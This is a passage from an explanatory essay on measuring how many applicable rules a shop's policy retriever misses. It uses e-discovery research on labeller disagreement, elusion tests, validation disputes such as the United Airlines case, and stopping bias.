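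Independence is guaranteed if the second "catch" is a random sample of pairs. The estimate c/b is then the share of applicable pairs in the sample that the retriever returned. This is the direct method from the previous section and requires just as much labelling. Comparing two real retrievers is therefore most useful as a warning of low recall. If their overlap implies low recall and they probably share blind spots, true recall is probably even lower.

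### Tests written for each rule

None of these methods gives much information about a rule that applies once in 10,000 situations. To see such a rule apply 59 times in random traffic, the shop would have to examine about 590,000 situations. It can instead write situations in which the rule applies and count how often the retriever returns the rule. Nearly every label is then positive, because the writer starts from the rule.

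As with randomly chosen applicable pairs, 59 independent passes without a failure certify 95 percent recall for that rule at 95 percent confidence.

| Recall target for each rule | Passes needed per rule | Tests for 1,000 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 29,000 |
| 95% | 59 | 59,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 299,000 |

The retriever can run these tests automatically, so most of the work is in writing them. The shop could begin with the 50 rules that would do the most harm if omitted. Testing those rules at the 95 percent target would take 2,950 tests.

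With many rules, some results will be wrong by chance. If every rule had exactly 95 percent recall, about 48 of the 1,000 would pass all 59 tests. To be 95 percent confident that every passing rule meets the target, the shop would need 194 passes per rule. Rules with good recall would also fail often, since a rule with 99 percent recall has only a 55 percent chance of passing all 59 tests.

The larger danger is that the tests resemble the rule more than they resemble real conversations. Someone who has just read "do not post a device with a damaged battery" will tend to write a test that mentions a damaged battery. Suppose half of the real conversations where this rule applies never mention a battery, and the retriever finds the rule in 99 percent of those that do but only 20 percent of those that don't. True recall is then about 60 percent. Yet if all 59 tests mention a battery, the retriever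 has a 55 percent chance of passing every one and being certified at 95 percent recall.

More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the certificate covers only the kind of situation the writer produces. Fifty-nine paraphrases of one story also aren't independent, and may provide little more evidence than a single test. It would be better for one person to turn the rule into facts, such as a swollen case and a laptop that runs hot, and for someone who has never seen the rule to write the customer's messages from them.

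Better still, the shop could find real cases through records that don't depend on the customer's wording. If its warehouse inspects returned laptops and notes which have swollen batteries, the shop can check whether the retriever found the battery rule for those customers' first messages. These cases include customers who never used the word, but not those who gave up on the return or whose parcel never reached the warehouse.

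## Errors in the labels

The calculations so far assume that every label is correct. But people who label documents often disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier decisions. When very few pairs apply, a labeller who is right 99.5 percent of the time can make a retriever with 97 percent recall appear to have less than 40 percent.

### How often reviewers agree

A company choosing a document-review supplier had five suppliers and a law firm label the same 28,000 documents, and later added labels from a second law firm. Barnett and Godjevac analysed the seven sets of labels in *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?* Each team had 6 to 17 lawyers, about three hours of training on the case and a written protocol. The teams judged each email together with its attachments, which left about 12,100 items to compare.

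The share of items that a team marked relevant ranged from 23 to 54 percent. All seven teams agreed on 43 percent of the items, marking 9 percent relevant and 34 percent irrelevant. The company never found a winner, because it did not trust either law firm's labels enough to grade the suppliers by them.

Label differences this large can determine measured recall. The strictest team marked 2,799 items relevant and the most inclusive team marked 6,570. The strictest team's recall could therefore be at most 43 percent against the most inclusive team's labels, while the most inclusive team's recall could be as high as 100 percent against the strictest team's.

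The plain agreement rate can hide such differences when few items are relevant. Suppose two labellers each decide that 0.5 percent of pairs apply, but never choose the same pair. They still agree on 99 percent of all pairs. Researchers therefore also report overlap, which is the number of items that both labellers marked positive divided by the number that at least one of them did. Another common measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

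κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement. For these two labellers it is about 0, and so is their overlap.

Labellers seem to agree more when terms are precisely defined. Roegiest and McNulty (2019), in *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence*, asked nine lawyers at their company to mark five kinds of clause in 50 contracts. Kappa between pairs of lawyers averaged about 0.75, compared with 0.31 to 0.59 in the e-discovery studies they cite. Roegiest and McNulty suggest this is because a term like "change of control" has a precise legal meaning, while people can reasonably disagree about whether an email is about fantasy football. The lawyers also shared their company's definitions, so lawyers from different firms would probably agree less. Even with shared definitions, individual lawyers marked anywhere from 6 to 12 instances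 of the rarest clause. The shop's labellers will likewise probably agree more about a 30-day return window than about whether a customer is in distress.

Even a single expert can label the same document differently on a second review. Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, studied Roger Christman, an archivist who had reviewed 401,960 emails from a Virginia governor's administration. At least two years later, Christman relabelled a sample of 2,798 of them without seeing his earlier labels. The overlap between the two reviews was 81 percent for emails under a legal hold, 60 percent for emails that belonged in the archive and 64 percent for archived emails that had to stay restricted.

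### Mistakes or differences of opinion

Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, investigated whether reviewers disagree because they make mistakes or because the question has no clear answer. More care reduces only the first kind of disagreement.

Eleven people, mostly well-known e-discovery lawyers and judges, were first asked to pick out which of 25 letter Ts were taller than they were wide, without using a ruler. They gave nine different answers, and their accuracy ranged from 48 to 96 percent. A ruler would have settled every case, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a question has no right answer.

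Grossman and Cormack then examined the Enron trials, in which teams could appeal against the first reviewers' labels to a senior lawyer who had written the guidelines for the request. The teams appealed 2,976 of about 49,000 labels and won 89 percent of the appeals. Grossman and Cormack examined up to 50 overturned labels of each type for each request. They judged the senior lawyer clearly right in almost 90 percent of cases and considered only about 5 percent arguable, though they had expected most to be arguable. In one case, the first reviewer had marked an email as being about the destruction of documents, apparently because it contained the phrase "rip it to shreds".

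This is good evidence that many disagreements are plain mistakes, but it probably overstates their share. The study covered only successful appeals, and teams had reason to appeal the labels they were most likely to overturn. The two researchers were also not impartial, since Grossman had been the senior lawyer for one of the requests. When she reconsidered ten of her own contested decisions without seeing her earlier answers, she confirmed five, reversed three and called two arguable.

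Cormack and Grossman's later work gives more weight to ambiguity. In 2017, they treated a label as evidence of relevance instead of as the truth. Christman had labelled the 901 disputed emails a third time and called this "a challenging review", which suggests that many of them were hard to classify. In their 2020 guide, Grossman and Cormack write that two competent teams agree on at most about 70 percent of the documents that either marks relevant, and attribute this to the subjectivity of relevance. Carelessness may explain the disagreements for some reviewers and ambiguity for others. The first reviewers in the Enron trials were law students and contract lawyers, who may have made more careless mistakes than a senior archivist would.

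The shop can separate the two problems by letting labellers mark a pair as "arguable". It can then calculate recall once with the arguable pairs counted as applicable and once without them. If the results differ a lot, the shop needs to clarify its rules or its labelling instructions before it can measure recall well.

### Why rare positives magnify errors

Suppose the retriever's elusion is 0.01 percent, so it missed 980 of the 9.8 million unreturned pairs. It returned 30,000 applicable pairs, so its recall is 97 percent. A labeller recognises all of the misses but also wrongly says "applies" for 0.5 percent of the pairs that don't apply. These errors add about 49,000 false misses to the estimate and lower measured recall to 37.5 percent. In a sample of 3,000 unreturned pairs, the labeller would report about 15 misses, and there is a 74 percent chance that none would be real.

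| Share of non-applicable pairs wrongly marked "applies" | Measured recall (true recall 97%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 0.01% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 37.5% |
| 1% | 23% |

The same error rate has little effect on the count for the returned pairs. Of the 200,000 pairs that the retriever returned, 170,000 don't apply, so mislabeling 0.5 percent of them would add only 850 to the 30,000 that do.

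False misses can also make a good retriever fail a certification test. The smallest test for 95 percent recall needed 18,600 labels without a miss. If the labeller wrongly marks one pair in 10,000 as "applies", even a perfect retriever would pass this test only 16 percent of the time.

Similarly, in the Enron trials, the best recall estimates for four of the requests rose from below 20 percent with the first reviewers' labels to about 80 percent after the appeals, according to Cormack and Grossman. They dispute an earlier analysis that blamed reviewer bias, arguing that ordinary reviewers would have produced the same result if they recognised more than 70 percent of relevant emails and wrongly accepted far fewer than 1 percent of the others. For the request about "prepay transactions", the senior lawyer overturned 363 of the 603 "relevant" labels.

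The appeals may have left some relevant emails labeled "not relevant", because no team had an incentive to challenge that label on an email that no team had submitted. The final recall estimates may therefore be somewhat too high.

Overlooking applicable pairs doesn't always bias measured recall. Suppose a labeller overlooks 30 percent of applicable pairs, whether or not the retriever returned them. The labeller would then count 21,000 returned pairs and 686 that the retriever missed, and measured recall would still be 97 percent. This holds only if the same labeller judges both the returned and the unreturned pairs.

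The errors don't cancel out when the labeller tends to miss the same pairs as the retriever. Suppose elusion is actually 0.1 percent, so that the retriever missed 9,800 pairs and recall is 75 percent. Most of the misses involve customers who describe signs of a damaged battery without mentioning the battery. The labeller doesn't connect those signs to a battery either, so it recognises only a tenth of the misses, though it recognises all the returned pairs. Measured recall is then 97 percent, the same as a perfect labeller would report for the better retriever.

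### Blind labels and second opinions

The validation protocol by Grossman and Cormack is designed to make the labels independent of the review being tested. An expert labels 400 documents that the reviewers marked relevant, 400 that they marked irrelevant and 1,600 that the software excluded. The documents come in a random or arbitrary order, and the expert can't see a document's group, earlier labels or software score. The shop would also have to hide the agent's reply, because a reply that follows a rule suggests that the retriever returned that rule.

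Blinding removes the temptation to favor the retriever, but not shared blind spots. The mix of pairs in the queue can also affect the labels. Cormack and Grossman cite studies suggesting that reviewers become less likely to mark a document relevant when more of the documents they see are relevant. The shop should therefore keep the mix roughly constant if it wants to compare recall from month to month.

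Independent labels also make high scores harder to reach. If two competent people agree on 70 percent of the positives, a system that judges rules as well as a person will score about 70 percent when someone else's labels are the standard. This limit matters most for a retriever that gives a yes or no on each rule, because one that always returns 20 rules can include doubtful ones as well. In a simulation by Cormack and Grossman, software showed reviewers 94 percent of the relevant documents, with a precision of 6 percent, and the reviewers then accepted 55 percent of the relevant documents.

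A second opinion can correct some errors with little extra work. In the same simulation, a second reviewer looked only at documents on which the first reviewer and the software disagreed. This added about 750 documents to the 22,900 the first reviewer had read, and it raised recall from 55 to 64 percent without lowering precision.

The shop could have a second person check the 15 or so supposed misses in its sample of 3,000. If the two labellers' errors are independent, both will wrongly accept about one non-applicable pair in 40,000. There would then be about 245 false misses across the store, and measured recall would be 96 percent. But almost any labeller would misjudge some pairs. If the second labeller repeated a tenth of the first labeller's errors, there would be 4,900 false misses and measured recall would be 84 percent.

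Checking only the supposed misses can remove false misses but can't find real ones that the first labeller overlooked, so it can only raise measured recall. The second labeller should also see some of the pairs that the first one rejected, mixed in so that the first labeller's answers aren't obvious.

### Correcting for known error rates

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. The Rogan–Gladen correction works backwards from the test's error rates. If labellers mark a share p of the sampled pairs as applicable, recognise a share s of the pairs that do apply and wrongly accept a share f of those that don't, then

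true share = (p − f) / (s − f).

In the example with 980 misses, p is about 0.51 percent, f is 0.5 percent and s is 100 percent. The formula gives the correct elusion of 0.01 percent. But the result depends on the small difference between p and f, so a slight error in f changes it a lot. If the shop estimated f at 0.45 percent, it would calculate 5,900 misses and a recall of 84 percent. If it estimated f at 0.52 percent, the formula would give a negative number of misses. To estimate f to within 0.01 percentage points, the shop would need about 1.9 million pairs that it already knows don't apply.

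The correction is more useful where misses are common, as in the group of 50,000 high-scoring pairs from the stratified sample. Suppose labellers mark 2.5 percent of this group as applicable, with f at 0.5 percent and s at 90 percent. The corrected number of misses is then about 1,120. Changing f to 0.45 percent raises it only to about 1,140.

Estimating s is difficult for a different reason. The shop could test labellers on pairs that it knows apply, but labellers would seem more accurate on the obvious ones than they are on the pairs that the retriever missed.

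**Prediction-powered inference.** This newer method combines many labels from a model with a few from people. The model labels every pair in a group of N, people label a random sample of n, and the difference between them corrects the model's total:

missed pairs ≈ pairs the model accepts + N/n × (sampled pairs only people accept − sampled pairs only the model accepts).

Suppose a model accepts 998 of the 50,000 high-scoring pairs. People label 1,000 of those 50,000 pairs and find three misses that the model rejected and one pair that it wrongly accepted. The estimate is 998 + 50 × (3 − 1), or 1,098 misses. If the human labels are correct, the estimate is right on average, however bad the model is.

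A good model makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the group contains 1,000 misses, and the model recognises 900 of them and wrongly accepts 98 other pairs. It is then wrong about 198 pairs, and each human label adds about as much precision as five labels would without the model.

For the whole unreturned set, though, the method can make the estimate less precise. If 980 of the 9.8 million pairs are misses, a model that wrongly accepts 0.1 percent of the rest makes about 9,800 errors. Estimating those errors from a small sample is harder than estimating the 980 misses directly, and the margin of error would be about three times as wide as without the model. The shop can avoid this by giving the model's labels less weight in both parts of the formula.

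The method also does little to raise the guaranteed minimum. Unless the shop makes assumptions about which misses the model can recognise, a sample of 2,000 human labels with no misses is still consistent with up to about 14,600 misses in the group of 9.75 million. The method also treats human labels as correct, so the estimate doesn't account for anything the labellers consistently overlook.

### Language models as labellers

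No team of people could label all 9.8 million unreturned pairs, but a language model might. Supporters of model labels point out that a model doesn't have to be very accurate to match human reviewers. Cormack and Grossman report an earlier estimate that the first reviewers in the Enron trials had an average recall of 59 percent and an average precision of 32 percent. Critics objected that those reviewers were unskilled or badly supervised.

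That objection applies less to Christman, the archivist. Cormack and Grossman trained software on labels from the first review, then compared its choices with those made in both reviews. The figures show the overlap for each pair.

| Labels compared | Legal hold | Archive | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second review | 81% | 60% | 64% |
| Software and first review | 79% | 70% | 68% |
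| Software and second review | 80% | 62% | 56% |

For two of the three tasks, the software matched the second review about as well as the archivist's own first review did. Current language models are much more capable than this 2017 software, so the result supports using models as labellers. But the table also shows that the software agreed more with the first review, from which it had learned, than with the second, by 8 percentage points for the archive emails and 12 for the restricted emails. Testing it against the first review's labels would therefore have overstated its accuracy.

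Lawyers disagree about whether human review improves on the software's choices. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues say in *Humans Against the Machines* that their data show attorney review significantly improves a document production. Grossman and Cormack (2021) reply that manual screening raises precision but lowers recall. They also say the study contains a material error, which Keeling and colleagues deny. For measuring missed rules, a loss of recall would be more serious than a loss of precision.

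The closest evidence from rule-selection systems is the Wikipedia experiment by Sun and colleagues, although their model judged corrected sentences, not whether rules applied. The model and the two human raters ranked the methods in the same order, and the raters' agreement had a kappa of 0.68 to 0.75. But the model gave the condition checker a score of 68 percent, while the raters, who judged only some of the sentences, gave it 92 percent.

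Labels that are good enough for ranking systems can still be too inaccurate for measuring any one of them. Roegiest and McNulty cite a study by Voorhees in which the overlap between assessors was 42 to 49 percent, yet the ranking of search systems hardly depended on whose labels were used. Systematic errors are more dangerous. Carterette and Soboroff (2010), in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, found that such errors could change rankings considerably, even though averages held up well. A model used for labelling would make systematic errors if it favoured the kind of rule one retriever tends to return.

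A model's labels also depend on how the rules are written. When Sun and colleagues skipped the step that makes conditions specific, their model matched 34 basketball rules to each problem instead of 14. Vague conditions such as "when the contract is sufficiently large" were easier to accept. Vague rules could therefore lead a model to report thousands of false misses.

On this evidence, the shop can reasonably use a model to find likely misses and to compare similar retrievers. It still needs human labels from a random sample for a certificate, because errors in the model's labels directly affect the recall figure.

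### When the same model retrieves, labels and acts

Sun and colleagues tested one set-up in which DeepSeek-V4 both selected the rules and did the task. If the shop built its system this way and used the same model and prompt to label the pairs, the labels would match the retriever's choices almost exactly. Measured recall would be close to 100 percent, whatever the retriever had missed. In a similar example from Grossman and Cormack, a copy of the standard scores perfectly against that standard but no more than about 70 percent against an independent one.

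Cormack and colleagues regard this kind of circularity as common in lawsuits, according to a summary of their 2024 study, because the same review decisions help train the software, determine when the search stops and validate the result. In a policy system, the model can also make the same mistake twice. If it doesn't connect a bulging laptop with a damaged battery when it selects rules, it probably won't ask about the battery when it replies to the customer.

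Using a different prompt or a model from another developer should reduce the overlap in errors, but it doesn't guarantee that the errors are independent. Models can learn the same tendencies from similar training data or from the same people's labels. Roegiest and McNulty trained a separate model on each lawyer's labels and found that the models disagreed about as much as the lawyers had. If the shop gives two different models the same worked examples, both may copy the mistakes in them.

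If the shop has found some of the retriever's misses without using the labelling model, it can test directly whether that model overlooks them too. Suppose its warehouse records reveal 50 swollen laptop batteries for which the retriever missed the battery rule. The shop mixes these cases with others and gives them to the labelling model. If the model recognises only 5 of the 50, it probably overlooks most other misses of this kind too. If it recognised only 10 percent of all the retriever's misses, 980 correctly labelled misses would imply about 9,800 real ones, and recall would be 75 percent instead of 97. With only 50 test cases, the 95 percent interval for recall would run from about 50 to 87 percent.

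## Disputes over what a validation sample proves

Two lawyers can agree on every label in a validation sample and still disagree about what it proves. The sample may leave out the part of the collection where most of the misses are, including documents that someone discarded before the review began. Recall also gives a trivial email and a confession equal weight, even when it is measured exactly. Lawyers have argued over these problems, and policy systems have them too.

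### Is an elusion test enough?

Many document reviews end with an elusion test, which uses a single random sample from the discard pile. Lilith Bat-Leah, who works for the e-discovery company Epiq, argues for it in an article for ACEDS. The alternative is a control set, a random sample of the whole collection, which has to be very large when few documents are relevant. An elusion test is easier to plan and lets reviewers use nearly everything they have read to train the software.

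In Bat-Leah's example, a review has found 4,000 relevant documents and left 100,000 unread. To reach 75 percent recall, it can have missed at most 1,333 relevant documents, or 1.33 percent of the unread ones. If a sample of 1,078 unread documents contains no more than seven relevant ones, it shows with 95 percent confidence that the review reached 75 percent recall. If the sample contains three, recall is between 83 and 99 percent. A control set that measured recall to within 5 percentage points would need about 5,000 documents.

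The example assumes that the lawyers labelled every document "with perfect accuracy". Douglas Forrest, a consultant who has advised plaintiffs in several large lawsuits, disputes this assumption in another ACEDS article. In the usual form of TAR, the software shows reviewers the most promising documents, and they accept or reject each one. An elusion test samples only the documents that no reviewer saw. Forrest illustrates the problem with an invented review of five million documents.

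| | Accepted by reviewers | Rejected by reviewers | Never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant documents in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

The elusion test compares the 250,000 accepted documents with the 80,000 missed ones and gives an estimated recall of 76 percent. Sampling all three groups gives an estimate of 37 percent, or 225,000 of 605,000 relevant documents. Nearly all of the difference comes from relevant documents that the reviewers rejected. Correcting only for the documents they wrongly accepted would lower the first estimate to 74 percent.

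O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues made the same comparison in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024), using real data from the Irish litigation over the failed insurer. Ten barristers searched 169,000 documents for ten topics, once with Grossman and Cormack's software and once with a leading commercial product. For six topics, an independent reviewer who did not know the earlier decisions then labelled samples from every part of both reviews, including the rejected documents. The researchers also ran the elusion test that the commercial product's maker recommends. The table shows the resulting estimates of that product's recall.

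| Topic | Sample from all parts | Elusion test, original reviewers | Same elusion sample, independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 55% | 91% | 40% |

With the original reviewers, the elusion test gave a higher recall figure than the fuller sample for five topics, by 16 to 36 percentage points, and a lower one for topic 4. Using a new reviewer didn't solve the problem. On topic 9, relabelling the same documents lowered measured recall from 91 to 40 percent. In an elusion sample of the usual size, about 2,400 documents, that drop corresponds to finding roughly 24 relevant documents instead of 2.

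The two searches also cast doubt on the 91 percent figure. With the commercial product, the barristers marked about 1,080 documents relevant to topic 9. If that were 91 percent of the total, the collection would contain about 1,190 relevant documents. But with the other software, they marked about 2,420. More generous labelling could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

Grossman and Cormack were among the researchers, so they were testing a rival to their own software. The size of each gap is uncertain because the study gives no confidence intervals and the case settled before the barristers had finished every review. But a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, which Forrest quotes, found a gap in the same direction. An elusion sample gave 100 percent recall, while an expert's blind review of a random sample from the whole collection gave 64 percent. Reviewers had wrongly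 rejected relevant documents, so those documents never reached the discard pile.

Forrest also reports that courts have begun to reject validation by elusion test alone, in lawsuits against Uber and over insulin prices. In the insulin case, Magistrate Judge Singh wrote in 2025 that the court was reluctant to impose a validation method on the party doing the search. But the judge found, on a "limited record", that the defendant had not shown that its elusion-based proposal was reasonable, and ordered a sample from all three groups. Forrest has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases.

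Roitblat (2016), in *Recall, Magical Thinking, and the Assessment of eDiscovery*, defends the measure itself. The completeness of a search is the share of all relevant documents that it found, and Roitblat counts elusion as one of several ways to estimate this share. That seems right, and the critics' fuller sample is another way. But Roitblat also reports that when two professional reviewers labelled the same documents, they agreed on only 28 percent of those that either had marked relevant, which is a good reason not to assume the reviewers' decisions are correct.

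A policy system that selects rules in two steps has the same weakness. Suppose the shop's system first prunes the store, then has a model check the conditions of the remaining rules. In one month, the pruning step removes 8 million pairs and the model rejects 1.8 million. The other 200,000 reach the prompt, and 30,000 of them apply. If 600 of the pruned pairs apply, a sample of only the pruned pairs would suggest a recall of about 98 percent. But if the model also rejected 9,000 pairs that apply, true recall is 76 percent. The shop should therefore sample from everything that didn't reach the prompt. It can label extra pairs from the model's rejections, where misses are much more common.

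### Does the sample have to cover the whole process?

Relevant documents can also be excluded before TAR begins if a party runs a keyword search first and gives the software only the matches. According to Serhan (2017), courts have disagreed about whether parties should run TAR on the keyword matches or on the whole collection, and have offered little guidance.

In the Biomet hip-implant case, the company used keywords and deduplication to cut 19.5 million documents to 2.5 million before applying TAR. The plaintiffs wanted TAR applied to all 19.5 million. The judge refused, citing the cost of a million dollars or more and the low elusion percentages mentioned earlier.

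In *The Implications of Rule 26(g) on the Use of Technology-Assisted Review*, Schieneman and Gricks (2013) used Biomet's samples to calculate recall, which the judge had not done. The whole collection contained an estimated 374,400 relevant documents. The keywords missed 146,640 of these and kept 60.8 percent of them, a figure that TAR could only lower.

Biomet's samples are not quite consistent with one another. One gives an estimate of over 410,000 relevant documents in the reduced set, which is more than the estimate for the whole collection. If we use that number instead and ignore duplicates, the keywords would have kept about 74 percent of the relevant documents. On either estimate, at least a quarter of the relevant documents were outside the set of 2.5 million, but a sample drawn only from that set could still have shown perfect recall.

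Schieneman and Gricks, both lawyers, used the case in a broader argument about what a lawyer certifies by signing a discovery response. Every search misses some relevant documents, and the other side can rarely spot the gaps, but TAR makes it possible to estimate how many documents were missed. Schieneman and Gricks concluded that the "reasonable inquiry" required by Rule 26(g) covers every step from collecting the documents to validating the result. In their view, the lawyer has to validate the result with a statistical sample, generally by estimating recall and precision. They considered elusion on its own misleading.

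However, Schieneman and Gricks also accepted keyword searches before technology-assisted review (TAR), if lawyers do them carefully. One reason was cost. Estimating the number of relevant documents to within a tenth takes a sample of about 3,450 if 10 percent of the collection is relevant, but about 34,000 if 1 percent is. Removing irrelevant documents first raises that percentage, so the sample can be smaller and cheaper. But they acknowledged that keywords can remove relevant documents too, and a sample of the remaining documents can't show how many.

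Grossman and Cormack (2014) replied the next year with comments in the same journal, the *Federal Courts Law Review*. *Comparing Active Learning to Random Sampling*, by Tredennick and Noel, explains that they were responding in part to the claim that the rule places "unique obligations" on parties that use TAR. The fullest summary of the dispute is in *Daubert, Rule 26(g) and the eDiscovery Turkey*, by Roitblat, an opponent. According to him, Grossman and Cormack argued that lawyers don't always need to measure the outcome of each review, because measurement is burdensome and can mislead, and that they should instead rely on scientific studies of whether a method works. Grossman and Cormack modeled this approach on the Daubert standard, which US federal courts use to decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough to admit.

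Grossman and Cormack compared a document review to roasting a turkey. Roitblat replied that a turkey cooked well in the laboratory may not taste as good when you cook it in your own kitchen. He also argued that Grossman and Cormack had overestimated the burden of measurement.

The later Irish study supports both sides. Its elusion tests show how misleading a measurement can be. But the recall of Grossman and Cormack's own software ranged from 56 to 93 percent across the six topics, even though the collection and stopping rule were the same. A lawyer who knew only that the software had done well in earlier studies could not have predicted which topics would have low recall.

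Grossman and Cormack's later advice is also closer to their opponents'. Their 2020 guide recommends a sample at the end of the review, with a separate group for documents that keywords excluded. Citing the 2014 reply, it says that recall should reflect the reviewers' final labels as well as the software's choices. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, they still warn that a "statistically significant" sample doesn't by itself show that a method is adequate. It seems sensible to choose a method using published studies, then sample the whole process to measure how well it worked in a given review.

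A rule can disappear before the retriever runs. The software that turns policy documents into rules may skip a paragraph. A rule added last week may not be in the search index yet. An access filter may hide the battery rule because it is in a warehouse manual that the customer-service agent isn't allowed to read. If the shop draws its sample from pairs in the index, none of these rules can appear as misses.

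Suppose 5 percent of applicable pairs involve rules lost in extraction, and the index or the access filter leaves out 3 percent of the rest. If the retriever finds 90 percent of what is left, overall recall is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90, or 83 percent, but recall measured on a sample from the index would still be 90 percent.

The shop can test for these losses with less effort than a litigant can, because its policy documents are a small, fixed collection. It can pick passages at random from the original documents, look for the corresponding rules in the index, and try to open them with the agent's own account. If 300 passages that contain rules all pass both checks, the shop can be 95 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of such passages are lost.

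But that percentage counts passages, and one lost passage might apply to half of all conversations. To estimate overall recall, the shop needs labellers who work from the original documents, including those the agent can't open. The narrower sample can still help find the cause of missed rules. If recall is 90 percent for rules in the index and 83 percent overall, improving the retriever would fix only part of the problem.

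### Does recall say anything about importance?

Recall gives every document the same weight. Roitblat discusses an objection in which 80 percent of the relevant documents are near copies of one another. A search that found only those would have 80 percent recall but could miss most of the information.

Conversely, a search with modest recall may have missed only repetitive or marginal documents. Grossman and Cormack apply this idea when they advise reviewers to continue until very few of the top-ranked remaining documents are relevant, and those few are "neither novel nor important". They say the review should resume if validation then finds a substantial number of novel or important documents. O'Halloran and colleagues likewise say that this kind of review tends to find the most important documents first, but they did not measure importance.

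In *Da Silva Moore*, the 2012 decision that approved the use of TAR, Judge Peck also considered more than the number of documents. He wrote that a proposed cutoff "doesn't work" if it leaves out a "tremendous number of highly responsive documents" (quoted in Schieneman and Gricks).

Roitblat replies that recall measures completeness and nobody has a practical way to measure importance. How much a document matters depends on what the lawyers already know. The tenth email to reveal a fact adds little, even if the first decided the case. Lawyers can't weight documents by importance in advance, because finding out which ones matter is the purpose of the review. Roitblat also doubts that a search with lower recall would often find better documents. People who read everything would probably overlook truly rare documents too. Roitblat accepts one partial solution that some reviews already use, which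 is to calculate a separate recall figure for "hot" documents, the ones most important to the case.

The claim that the missed documents don't matter needs separate evidence. Checking the top-ranked remaining documents isn't enough, because an important document in unusual words may rank near the bottom. A validation sample includes such documents, but usually contains too few misses to show what they are like. Suppose the shop labels 3,000 unreturned pairs and finds three misses, all trivial. At 95 percent confidence, up to 63 percent of all misses could still be serious. To show at the same confidence level that no more than 5 percent are serious, the shop would need a random sample of 59 misses, none of them serious.

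Roitblat's strongest argument, that importance can't be known in advance, is much weaker for rules, because the shop can read all 1,000 of them before any customer writes in and decide which would do the most harm if omitted. It can then calculate recall for those rules separately, as lawyers do for "hot" documents, and use written tests for the ones that rarely apply.

Whether a miss is novel depends on the other rules in the prompt. If two rules forbid refunds without proof of purchase, missing one of them probably does no harm. The battery rule is different because none of the 20 rules about returns and refunds would stop the agent from sending a postal label. To check this, a labeller has to see the returned rules, which would reveal that the retriever had rejected the pair. The labeller should therefore first decide whether the rule applies, without seeing the returned rules, and then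 judge whether the prompt already covered it.

Suppose a random sample contains 40 misses, and the second test finds that 36 of them repeat something in the prompt. If the retriever missed 3,000 pairs in the month, about 300 of those misses left the agent without any equivalent rule, with a 95 percent interval of about 80 to 710. Measured recall may be no higher than before, but the shop now knows roughly how many omissions could matter.

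### United Airlines' conflicting figures

A recall figure is also of little use if the party that did the search reports its validation incorrectly. This happened in *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation*, a class action against the four largest US airlines. Shortly before handing over its documents, United Airlines told the plaintiffs that TAR had achieved an estimated recall of 85 percent and precision of 58 percent on a control set. The plaintiffs calculated a recall of 97.4 percent and a precision of only 16.7 percent from data United gave them on a separate validation sample.

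The documents United handed over matched the second pair of figures. CloudNine's *Plaintiffs Granted Discovery Extension Due to Defendant's TAR Review Glitch* reports that only about 600,000 of the 3.5 million documents were relevant, a precision of 17 percent. At 58 percent precision, about 2 million would have been relevant.

Logikcull's *AI-Driven Discovery Process Produces Millions of Unresponsive Docs* recounts that United took weeks to explain the discrepancy. In late July 2018, United said it had misreported the control-set results. It also said precision was lower because recall was higher, which the plaintiffs said they did not understand.

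In principle, accepting lower-scoring documents raises recall and reduces precision. With about 616,000 relevant documents in the collection, a search with 85 percent recall and 58 percent precision would have returned about 900,000 documents. To reach 97.4 percent recall, United handed over 2.6 million more documents, of which only about 76,000 would have been relevant.

On September 13, 2018, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly gave the plaintiffs six more months for fact discovery, over the defendants' objections. She found that the production "varied greatly from the control set" in recall and precision and contained far more irrelevant documents than expected. The plaintiffs had argued that starting again was impossible because it would mean repeating all of the TAR training.

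The harm came from too many irrelevant documents rather than missing ones, and the corrected recall figure was higher than the one United first reported. A policy system could have the same problem. If the shop returned 200 rules per situation instead of 20, recall would almost certainly rise. But with about 33,000 applicable pairs among 2 million returned ones, precision could not exceed 1.7 percent, and the model would have to work from a much longer list of mostly inapplicable rules. The shop should therefore report precision and the number of returned rules along with recall.

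With all three numbers, anyone can also check whether two reports are consistent, because

total applicable pairs = returned pairs × precision / recall.

For a document search, the same formula gives the total number of relevant documents. United's control-set figures implied that about 2.4 million of the 3.5 million documents were relevant, while its validation sample implied about 600,000, so the two could not both be right.

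## Stopping at a recall target without biasing the test

United misreported its results, but a team that reports every number correctly can still mislead itself if it keeps testing until a result is good enough. Suppose the shop builds ten retrievers, each with recall just below 95 percent, and gives each a separate certification test that wrongly passes such a retriever 5 percent of the time. The chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. If one does, the shop would install it and report 95 percent confidence in it.

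This error, called sequential bias, arises when the decision to stop depends on the results so far. Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues describe a common source of it in *Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification*. Developers train a text classifier on more and more labels, test it after each round, and stop when its estimated performance first reaches the target.

### Why the first passing estimate is too high

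Many document reviews stop by the point estimate threshold (PET) rule. In a one-phase review, people label the documents that the software ranks highest, the software learns from those labels, and the cycle repeats until someone ends it. Before the review begins, the manager can find some relevant documents by random sampling, then track what share of them the review has reached. Under PET, the review ends as soon as that share equals the recall target.

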